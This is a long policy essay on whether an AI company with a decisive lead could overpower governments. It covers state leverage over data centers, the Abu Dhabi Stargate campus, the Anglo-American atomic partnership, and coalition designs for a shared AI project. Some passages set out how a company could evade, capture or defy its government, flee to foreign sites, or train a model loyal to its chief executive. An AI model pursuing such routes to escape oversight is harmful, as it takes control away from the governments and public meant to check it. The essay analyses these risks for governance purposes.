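*Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an extreme case in which one company's AI is far better than any other. The police and the military might then have no defense against it except the AI itself, and people would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company had trained the model to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on double agents.

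So far, depending on an AI company has not stopped the US government from acting against it. Trump banned Claude while the military was using it. But Anthropic's competitors had comparable models, and a company with a decisive lead would have no such competitors.

Dependence also gives officials a reason to take control earlier. *Questioning Power*, a personal blog post on the Pentagon dispute, summarizes the technology analyst Ben Thompson's reply to Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argued that if AI is that powerful, the US government cannot let a private company veto its use.

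The premise that the government would depend on the company's AI conflicts with the premise that the company could keep its capabilities secret, because agencies cannot depend on a system they have never used, and using it teaches them much of what it can do. A company could get around this by selling the government an older model and keeping its best one. Officials would then know roughly how capable the company had been a few months earlier. In a slow takeoff, that would be nearly as useful as knowing its current capabilities, but in a fast one it might be badly misleading.

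### What the state controls

*AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* argues that people who work on AI often imagine a contest between companies and treat governments as background. On one common view, the winning company must stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The essay argues that this would require gaining control of every government on Earth, and challenges the assumption that governments would allow it.

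The state's most obvious advantage is physical force. Police can enter an office or a data center, and an AI company has only private security guards to keep them out. *Questioning Power* argues that a raid might work even if a court later ruled it illegal, because a company that had lost three years could no longer compete. At METR's doubling rate, the length of tasks its rivals' models could complete would double ten times in three years, an increase of about a thousandfold.

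An AI company's dependence on electricity also gives the government leverage. The largest data centers use as much power as a city, which makes them easy to find and hard to move. Some have their own generators, but these still need fuel and permits. The Commerce Department decides whether to license exports of advanced chips to data centers abroad, and the government could ask Congress for similar powers over chips used at home. Cloud providers with large government contracts would also be under pressure to obey an order to cut off a customer.

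The company's people are subject to the state's laws as well. Courts can order them to testify and jail them if they refuse, and prosecutors can offer immunity to an engineer who cooperates. According to OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, so the government can put pressure on those people. Automation would reduce the number of engineers who mattered, but the company would still have a chief executive with a home and family in the country. Moving abroad would weaken some of the government's leverage, but the company would then have to deal with a new host government.

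All these powers work only if somebody decides to use them in time. Using some of them would also do harm. Cutting the power to a data center, for example, could stop services that hospitals and government agencies use. The harm would grow as the country came to depend more on the company, so the state's advantages are greatest early on, when it has the least evidence that it needs them.

### Evasion, capture and open defiance

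A company could outmaneuver its government through evasion, capture or open defiance. Evasion means keeping officials from finding out what the company is doing or from acting in time. Capture means bringing officials to serve the company's interests while they keep their formal powers. Open defiance means refusing a lawful order and resisting when the government tries to enforce it.

A company could most plausibly evade its government for a period of months, and doing so takes very little effort while federal testing remains voluntary. It could gain a lead in secret this way, but using that lead would be harder to hide. Training the next model takes more chips and electricity, and rivals will notice an attempt to dominate them.

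Capture is slower, but it could last much longer. Companies in many industries already influence their regulators with campaign money, jobs and expertise that the government lacks, so capture does not require a decisive lead or superhuman persuasion. An AI company would also have a product that agencies could not do without. Capture would be hard to recognize, because the laws and officials would look the same as before. The main obstacle is that a government has many parts. The National Security Agency used Anthropic's AI in 2026, but that did not win over the rest of the Pentagon. Rival companies lobby too, and elections replace some officials. A company allied with the president would face fewer of these obstacles, but the president would then share control of the lead.

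Open defiance is the least plausible route at present. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down its two best models within hours of a formal order, and it fought the Pentagon's ban only in court. To defy an order successfully, a company would need data centers that police could not enter or cut off, and staff willing to risk prison. Even rapid improvements in software cannot provide these quickly. A company might get them through government capture, if officials let it build its own power plants and armed defenses or gave it control of military systems. By then, an order to stop might come too late.

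## The Abu Dhabi AI campus and who controls computing power abroad

OpenAI and its partners are preparing an AI site in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), that will be one of the largest outside the United States. American police cannot raid a data center there, which might appeal to a company planning to defy its home government. But UAE police could raid it, and the site depends on American chips that Washington can stop supplying.

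### Stargate UAE in late 2026

The US and UAE presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi AI campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a planned 5-gigawatt campus. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

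The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company is unlikely to defy the state. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned campus, to start running in 2026 but had not given a specific date.

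About 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data center, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of the campus would hold about 70,000 chips, and the whole campus would hold about 1.75 million.

The site will probably be used mostly to answer users' requests. Nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. The same chips could also train models if OpenAI or someone else chose to use them for that.

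### What Washington asked for, and what it gave up

In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the UAE pledged to invest a total of $1.4 trillion over ten years and could buy up to 500,000 chips a year. Washington was cautious at first, licensing only chips that American companies would operate. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, buy up to 35,000 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements (MEI's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026)).

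In July 2026 the department dropped most of this. Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced chips without a license, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Eight American companies can too, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft but not Anthropic. Just Security argues that the United States got little in return and lost some of its ability to see how well Emirati data centers protect model weights.

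The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department decides otherwise. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. If it does, Washington will be able to give orders to the company that built the site as well as to the companies that use it.

### Who can do what to a data center abroad

Four parties have some control over a site like this, and they can act at very different speeds.

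The operator has the passwords, so its engineers can start or stop a model within minutes, often from another continent. Nobody else can do this without their help. The operator's home state can order those engineers to act without sending anyone to the site, and can fine or jail executives who refuse.

The state where the building stands can send in police, cut the electricity or stop the staff from leaving. It can seize the machines in a day. Getting a useful model out of them is harder, because the weights may be encrypted and the people who understand them may be in California.

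A state that exports chips cannot turn off the ones it has already sold. It can refuse to license new chips, spare parts and software, so its leverage grows as the old chips fail or become outdated. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares a country that depends on foreign AI to an air force that relies on another country's airfields and could lose access to them. At the Abu Dhabi campus the dependence is mutual, since OpenAI would rely on Emirati land and electricity while the UAE relies on American chips.

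The United States has an unusually strong position in Abu Dhabi because it is both the chip exporter and the home state of OpenAI and Oracle. Its powers are different in Saudi Arabia, where Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, as the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September. The kingdom does not have the UAE's license-free status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), so Washington can reconsider each time Humain wants more chips. But Washington has less power over Humain's managers, because they work for a Saudi company in Saudi Arabia.

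In France, the Emirati investment firm MGX is helping to pay for a data center near Paris whose main customer will be the French AI company Mistral. Because Mistral would be operating in its home country, no foreign government could order it to switch off its model. The UAE would have a financial stake and the US government could withhold chips, but the French government could enter the building and give orders to the people who run it. A government that wants to control an AI lead is therefore much safer hosting a domestic company than a foreign one.

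### The November rule on Chinese customers

Until recently a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them in another country. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing time over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

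A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 gets around the problem by controlling the chips instead of the computing time. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million on the government's measure of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. The rule counts connected sites together, so a large operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's computing among them.

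The rule can also apply after a sale if a data center starts giving Chinese customers more computing power than the threshold allows, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the sale. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That penalty only deters operators that want more American chips, which for now includes almost everyone who builds large AI data centers outside China.

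G42 has to comply too, because its July approval does not override rules about how a buyer uses the chips. In July, Just Security warned that the UAE's new status removed the old licenses' limits on Chinese remote use. The November rule restores much of that control.

The same rule also abolished the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Under the earlier regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, approved data center companies could store an advanced model's weights only in certain countries. Washington could still require a license by letter, as it did for Anthropic in June. Its legal case would be stronger than it was then, because sending weights to Abu Dhabi is much more clearly an export than answering a prompt from there.

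### If Washington says stop and Abu Dhabi says continue

Suppose that in 2027 OpenAI runs its best model at the site, and the Commerce Department orders the company to shut the model down everywhere. Emirati ministries and hospitals have come to rely on the model, so the UAE orders the site's operator to keep it running.

In the first hour, Washington would probably win. Anthropic needed less than five hours to comply in June, including the time it spent deciding how. OpenAI's engineers could delete the weights from the Abu Dhabi machines by sending a command from San Francisco. To stop them, Emirati officials would have to hear about the order, reach the building and cut its outside connections before the command arrived, which they could do only if they had prepared for it.

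Over the first month, the result depends on whether a readable copy of the weights remains on the machines. If it does, the UAE can keep running the model for as long as it has power and technicians. Keeping technicians could be difficult. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, and foreign staff might leave, especially Americans who risked prosecution at home. If OpenAI deleted the weights in time, the UAE would still have very good chips but would have to load another developer's model.

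Encryption makes a third outcome possible, in which the UAE holds the weights but cannot read them. OpenAI could encrypt the weights and keep the keys in the United States, releasing them only to chips that pass a remote check. This protection is less reliable over months than over days, because a state that had seized the machines would have time to attack them. In 2025 researchers with physical access to Intel and AMD processors defeated similar protections.

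After a year, Washington would normally regain the advantage, because the UAE's copy would not have improved, newer models would have surpassed it, and G42 would have received no new American chips. Washington could also freeze some of the more than $1 trillion that Emiratis have invested in the United States.

| Copies of the weights in Abu Dhabi | First hour | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
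| Encrypted, with the keys in the US | Washington | Washington | Probably Washington |
| Readable, but OpenAI can delete them remotely | Washington, unless the UAE is prepared | Whoever acted first | Washington, if takeoff is slow |
| Readable, on machines the UAE already controls | UAE | UAE | Washington, if takeoff is slow |

A fast takeoff could reverse the last column. If the captured model could do AI research by itself, the UAE could use a gigawatt of chips to improve it and might not need another American shipment for a long time. OpenAI would have the same model and far more chips in the United States, but Washington would have ordered it to shut the model down there. To keep its lead, Washington would have to let OpenAI turn the model back on, which would be awkward if it had ordered the shutdown because the model was dangerous.

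The UAE would have strong reasons to give in long before that. It hosts American troops and relies on the United States for help against Iran. More likely, the UAE would delay compliance for a few days and negotiate something in return.

### Data embassies

Governments have tried to settle some of these conflicts in advance with "data embassies", data centers that a host country agrees to treat somewhat like foreign diplomatic premises. Estonia made the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017 to keep backups of its most important government records abroad. Luxembourg's officials may not search or seize the equipment. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies operate data centers in the kingdom under foreign law.

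If the Abu Dhabi site had this status, the UAE's order to keep the model running would breach a treaty. That would help Washington in court and make other countries more reluctant to trust the UAE with their data. But Emirati officers could still enter the site, and its electricity would still come from outside. Estonia can accept that risk because its data embassy in Luxembourg holds copies, and it could keep governing if Luxembourg seized them. A government whose only large AI cluster was abroad would lose much more if the host country seized it.

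A data embassy would also give a company little protection from its home government, because it is meant to extend that government's law to foreign soil. A company that moved to an American data embassy to avoid Washington would still be subject to American law.

### Attacks on Gulf data centers

Iran had no legal claim to any of these sites, but in 2026 it showed that it could put some of them out of action. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, it deliberately targeted two Amazon data centers in the UAE on March 1, according to Clancy and Naugle, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

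In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of the site's supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. The Straits Times reports that the UAE is now likely to spread the later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains, with their own air defenses. G42 says work is going as planned.

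These changes would protect the computers from Iran but make it harder for the United States to disable them in a serious dispute with the UAE. The United States can easily watch one campus beside an air base full of American troops, but several bunkers in the mountains of Fujairah, with Emirati air defenses, would give the UAE much more secure custody of whatever was inside.

The war has also weakened the commercial case for building in the UAE. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center there took about 22 months, slightly less than in the United States. According to an analysis in Just Security, a six-month delay, modest war insurance and a 10 percent increase in construction costs (excluding computing equipment) would together reduce returns below those in the United States.

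### Foreign sites as an escape route

A company could use a foreign site to survive a raid at home. If it kept a readable copy of its weights in Abu Dhabi, officers who seized its American data centers would not have the only copy, and the company could threaten to continue operating abroad. But its executives and most of its researchers would still be in the United States, where a court could order them to delete the foreign copy. China had the same kind of leverage over Manus through its founders.

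If the leaders also left the United States, they would need a government willing to protect them from Washington and enough chips to stay ahead. OpenAI can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a license because its headquarters are in the United States. The November rule gives American companies similar treatment in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where other buyers now need licenses. A company that moved its headquarters out of the United States to escape American orders would therefore lose its easiest access to new chips. So far the pressure has been to become American, and G42 has reportedly promised to do so.

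The company would also be trading one government for another. In the United States, Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win part of its case. A company that fled to the Gulf with the world's most capable AI would depend on a ruling family for electricity and protection, and would have nowhere else to go if the family wanted a copy of the model's weights.

### What a host could demand

The UAE could more plausibly ask for a share of the lead than take all of it. It might ask for computing time, and G42 was reportedly due to get 20 percent of the yearly chip quota (up to 100,000 chips). It might also ask for early access to new models, or for a copy of them on machines its own government controls. A copy would be worth more because OpenAI could not switch it off.

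Abu Dhabi can also buy shares in OpenAI. The company signed several agreements with Abu Dhabi this fall, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Even if those funds supplied all $30 billion, they would own between 3 and 4 percent of the company at the March valuation, and the OpenAI Foundation would still choose its directors.

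How much a host can demand depends on how badly the company needs the site. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, so it could lose the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi without losing a lead. It would depend far more on a 5-gigawatt campus, particularly if American towns kept refusing new data centers. During a fast takeoff, OpenAI could not replace that much capacity in time, so the UAE could demand a great deal to keep the power on.

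## The British-American atomic partnership and its breakdown after 1945

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain agreed to develop the atomic bomb together and to use it only if both consented. By January 1948 Britain had given up its right of consent, and Congress had made it a crime to share most of the technology with any other country. The partnership is probably the closest precedent for allies sharing a project that could give whoever controlled it a decisive lead.

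### Britain's early lead

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium, not the tons most scientists had assumed. A committee of senior British scientists, code-named MAUD, studied the idea for a year and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. By September Prime Minister Winston Churchill and his military chiefs had agreed to build one, making Britain the first state to decide to do so, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. At the time, President Franklin Roosevelt's chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, were still wondering whether the work was worth continuing.

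Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, thought that whoever had a plant for enriching uranium "should be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world". He trusted the Americans but did not want Britain at their mercy, so he opposed asking them to build it. In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, and then said only that he was considering the matter. The historian Sabine Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, counts this among his more serious errors in dealing with the United States.

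Britain's position soon weakened. The American program sped up after the attack on Pearl Harbor, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. In June 1942 Churchill asked Roosevelt for a partnership on equal terms. A month later John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that its research was "a dwindling asset".

### The cut in exchange, 1942–43

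General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, in September 1942. His biographer Robert Norris writes, in a comment on *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), that Groves effectively limited any British participation or exchange of information. In December, Bush's *Present Status and Future Program* (1942) asked the administration for clear instructions on what to tell the British. The policy that followed in January let the Americans share information only where British help would benefit the project.

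This was a reasonable way to run a wartime program. The United States was paying for nearly everything, and Britain could not build a large plant during the war, so plant designs would have helped it only afterwards. But the Americans wanted British results. Churchill complained in a telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), that the War Department was asking about British experiments while "refusing altogether any information about theirs". The US State Department's *List of papers* shows that he sent Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins four messages on the subject in five weeks. Hopkins promised a reply in March and was still promising one in mid-April.

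### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership at Quebec on August 19, 1943. According to Lee, Churchill agreed in return that an American would command the invasion of Normandy. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces the text, which contains five undertakings:

- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
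- Neither would give anyone else information about it without the other's consent.
- The president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could get from atomic energy after the war.
- The two governments would set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington and exchange information under agreed rules.

Each country formally had a veto over the other's use of the atomic bomb, but only Britain's veto mattered in practice, because only the United States was about to have a bomb.

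The committee had three American members (Bush, Conant and Secretary of War Henry Stimson), two British members (Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin) and one Canadian, C. D. Howe. It agreed on the program of work, divided scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. It had no voting rule, and each government controlled its own members, so the committee could not overrule Washington.

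The committee's members and their immediate advisers could discuss everything, and scientists in the two countries could talk freely if they worked on the same part of the project. But they could exchange information about building and running large plants only under special arrangements, which the committee had to approve case by case. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to the information it would most need to build its own bomb.

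The British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, never had more than about 30 people, though nearly a third of its long-term members led research groups. The factories that made the bomb's fuel were both in the United States, at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and employed about 125,000 people between them at their peaks.

Britain used its right of consent once. On July 4, 1945, its representative told the committee that his government agreed to the bombing of Japan, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The United States bombed Hiroshima 33 days later. If Britain had refused, it would have had to rely on the Americans to keep their word, because they held the bombs and the aircraft.

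### The Hyde Park memorandum

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They agreed that "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses of atomic energy should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". They also rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project and seek international control. The physicist Niels Bohr had been urging both of them to be more open, and their agreement called for enquiries into his activities (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

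This was the strongest promise Britain ever received, since neither country could end the partnership alone. But Roosevelt told almost nobody about it. Brown writes that he told no one in his government, which may be a slight overstatement. According to a note on the British copy, Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, received a copy to pass to Cherwell. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials could not find an authenticated text. Stimson had to ask the British for one, and Churchill sent him a photograph of it with a short letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

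Roosevelt often left his experts out of atomic talks with Britain. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush complains that the president had made broad statements about relations with Britain in front of Cherwell without consulting anyone who worked closely on the project.

### How cooperation ended

In November 1945 the new leaders, President Harry Truman and Prime Minister Clement Attlee, met Canada's prime minister in Washington. The three signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Officials then tried to write a replacement for the Quebec Agreement.

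By April 1946 Britain and the United States were deadlocked over atomic cooperation. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson's State Department history of the dispute, gives two American objections. The United Nations Charter required members to register new international agreements, and the Americans feared that publicizing one would harm talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans did not want to help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

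Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to the results. Truman answered that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise before he signed.

Meanwhile, Congress was writing a law on atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill was much freer and less secret, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013). But in February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, which included a British physicist from the wartime project. The bill's section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control". Truman signed the McMahon Act in August. It banned the sharing of information on how to make atomic weapons or their fuel, with death as the maximum penalty. British scientists still at Los Alamos could no longer read reports they had once used.

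Congress passed the act largely unaware of the promises to Britain. It did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The Senate had never voted on the agreement, and the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) records no action by either country beyond signing it. After the act passed, American officials treated it as overriding the wartime promises.

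In January 1947 Attlee and a few ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Attlee had been asking Truman for cooperation since August 1945 and had received "soothing responses but little more", according to *What's the context?* (2022) on the British government's history blog. His foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had already told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

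### What Britain traded away in 1948

Britain still had uranium, because the partners had bought ore together since 1944, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and had divided new supplies equally from July 1946. American plants were running short of uranium, while Britain, which had no plants yet, had built up a stockpile of about 3,200 tons.

In November 1947 two Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, met Defense Secretary James Forrestal and Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Lovett wanted to end Britain's right of consent and move most of its uranium to North America. Forrestal records in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Vandenberg supported these aims and said that if Britain refused, he would propose conditions on its long-term aid. Britain badly needed that aid, which was to come through the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe.

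The British negotiators arrived with orders not to give up any uranium, but they went home midway through the talks and came back ready to agree. Under the settlement of January 7, 1948, the United States got two years of Congo uranium production and much of the British stockpile, while Britain received technical information in nine areas. The settlement also ended the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's right of consent and the American president's say over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy.

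In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, a draft of his remarks to Congress's atomic energy committee, Lovett (1948) describes the exchange of information as "heavily loaded in our favor". He also says his lawyers considered the settlement too informal to need the Senate's approval. So the administration ended one secret agreement by making another, although this time it told the committee.

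Attlee tried to regain some influence in December 1950, after Truman spoke publicly about using the bomb in Korea. Truman told him he would not consider using it without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. The next day Truman's advisers replaced the promise with a weaker public statement, and American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record*, adds that the British deleted it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

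### The British bomb and the settlement of 1958

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain again asked for full collaboration. Any small chance of a joint program ended in February 1950, when the authorities exposed Klaus Fuchs, a member of the wartime British team at Los Alamos, as a Soviet spy.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful, so Britain had only matched what the Americans had achieved in 1945. President Dwight Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act treated allies unreasonably, but a 1954 amendment did little for Britain. The decisive change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Britain was by then testing its own hydrogen bombs, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan proposed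 that the two countries pool their efforts.

In July 1958 Congress let the president share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed the Mutual Defense Agreement the same month, and it is still in force. Britain regained access to American technology, but not its general right of consent to the use of American bombs.

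### Which explanation fits

The Americans cut off information three years before the first spy scandal, so the scandals cannot explain how the breakdown began. But the scandals made the McMahon Act stricter and helped to end the talks of 1950. American fears about British security were also well founded. Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy at the British embassy, was one of the Combined Policy Committee's secretaries, and the US State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) lists him at a session that July. However, the United States shut Britain out in 1946, too late to protect what Fuchs had learned at Los Alamos.

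The McMahon Act is a stronger explanation, though more for why the break lasted so long than for why it began. It turned Truman's reluctance to share into a prohibition, so even a sympathetic president could not end the break without Congress. But Truman had refused to share plant designs before he signed it, and Lee describes recent research arguing that the act mostly wrote existing American policy into law.

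Senate ratification of the wartime agreements probably would not have saved the partnership. Senators would at least have known what the country had promised, but when Vandenberg and Hickenlooper found out about Britain's right of consent, they wanted to abolish it. A public debate in 1943 would also have revealed the bomb project to Germany.

Britain could not enforce its rights because the United States held the plants and bombs. But that does not explain why cooperation returned in 1958, when the United States had many more bombs than in 1946. By then Britain had become more useful, with working weapons and bombers to carry them, and the Americans were more worried about the Soviet Union.

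Britain's usefulness to the United States also seems to explain most of the other turning points. Roosevelt offered a joint project when British scientists were ahead, and his officials restricted exchange once the British had lost that lead. The exception is 1948, when Britain gave up its veto even though it had uranium that the Americans urgently needed. Britain needed American money and protection even more, so the United States could more easily refuse a deal.

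### Lessons for other shared projects

A partner's veto is weak if another partner has custody of everything the veto covers. Britain could have withheld uranium but could not have stopped an American bomber. The two governments had a good reason for this arrangement because, as they wrote in the Quebec Agreement, duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Any shared project will face the same choice, because building everything in one place is cheaper and faster but gives the host custody.

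Britain also waited too long to bargain. It could have had a nearly equal partnership in October 1941, when it was ahead and saw little need for one, but by the following June it was asking for one and could not get it. The promises it did obtain depended on Roosevelt and Churchill. Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Churchill lost an election that July, so officials who had not made the promises had to decide what they meant.

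Allies can share a powerful technology, as Britain and the United States did. Their wartime partnership produced a bomb in two years, British scientists took home much of what they had learned, and the partnership that began in 1958 has lasted far longer than the first one. But Britain's recovery after 1945 does not show that a partner who loses access can always recover what it lost. Britain needed almost six years from its decision to its first test, and twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the 1958 agreement. The United States did not use its lead to stop Britain in the meantime.

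### The comparison with the 2026 Anthropic order

Commentators recalled the McMahon Act when the Commerce Department's June 2026 order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. The order did not exempt Britain or the other close intelligence allies. According to The Spectator Australia, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the cutoff had come "by a decision taken in another country".

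The same article points out that the United States trusts its closest allies with the technology behind its nuclear submarines, but the AI order cut off their access just as it cut off China's. In 1946 Britain lost access to a project it had helped to start, while in 2026 it lost the use of a company's product.

Britain did not have to build a rival model to end the AI cutoff. But it has no lasting right to access, because the Commerce Department can still withdraw that access, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

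## How a coalition would make decisions about a shared lead

Britain's right of consent to the use of the atomic bomb gave it little control, because the United States had the bombs. To avoid the same problem, some designs for a joint AI project would lock the model so that no member could run it alone. Others would leave the United States in charge, with only a promise to consult its allies.

### What allies have agreed to by late 2026

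No coalition has a leading AI project. The nearest thing is Pax Silica, an agreement on supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. It covers minerals, energy, chips and data centers. Seven countries signed at first, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). In the text, which the Lithuanian government has published online, signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners.

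On November 15 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the UAE, signed a further declaration on protecting this technology and proposed five working groups. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments and how much money the United States has committed. The Netherlands, the only country that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, was not among the ten, though Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reported that it was expected to sign a week later.

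Membership in Pax Silica does not give an ally a say over what an American company trains or releases. Britain was a founding signatory and still lost access to Anthropic's best models in June. Yet Washington wants something in return for membership. In August, Stanciuc (2026) described in *Pax Silica* a draft US letter warning signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework.

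European governments have begun to work together without the United States. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that several of them will set up a European Future AI Lab with private partners and plan to open it in the second quarter of 2027. The lab will start with more than €1 billion, a small fraction of the $30 billion that Stargate UAE will cost. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden have also joined a French-led center for military AI, but its purpose is to share good practice, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026).

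### Four designs for a joint project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes the design closest to existing alliances. The US government would form a partnership with its democratic allies and the leading chip and AI companies. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some members of the EU. China would be excluded because of the risk of theft. The partnership's data centers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

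Belfield thinks the allies are unlikely to get votes, because any voting system might cause gridlock or let them outvote Washington. The US government would make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. In return for money, chips and researchers, the partners would get to use the models, either over the internet or, if security was good enough, through a licensed company or agency in their own country that held a copy of the weights. An ally with a copy could keep using the model after a quarrel with Washington.

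Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific, and comes with a draft treaty. It takes Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network, as its model. There would be nine founding members:

- the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence
- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain

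Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build its models. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. It would encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

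Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would get 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries that stayed out but stopped training their own leading models would share 10 percent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and would have the right to buy advanced chips. Countries outside the project that followed its rules would get access to some of its models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

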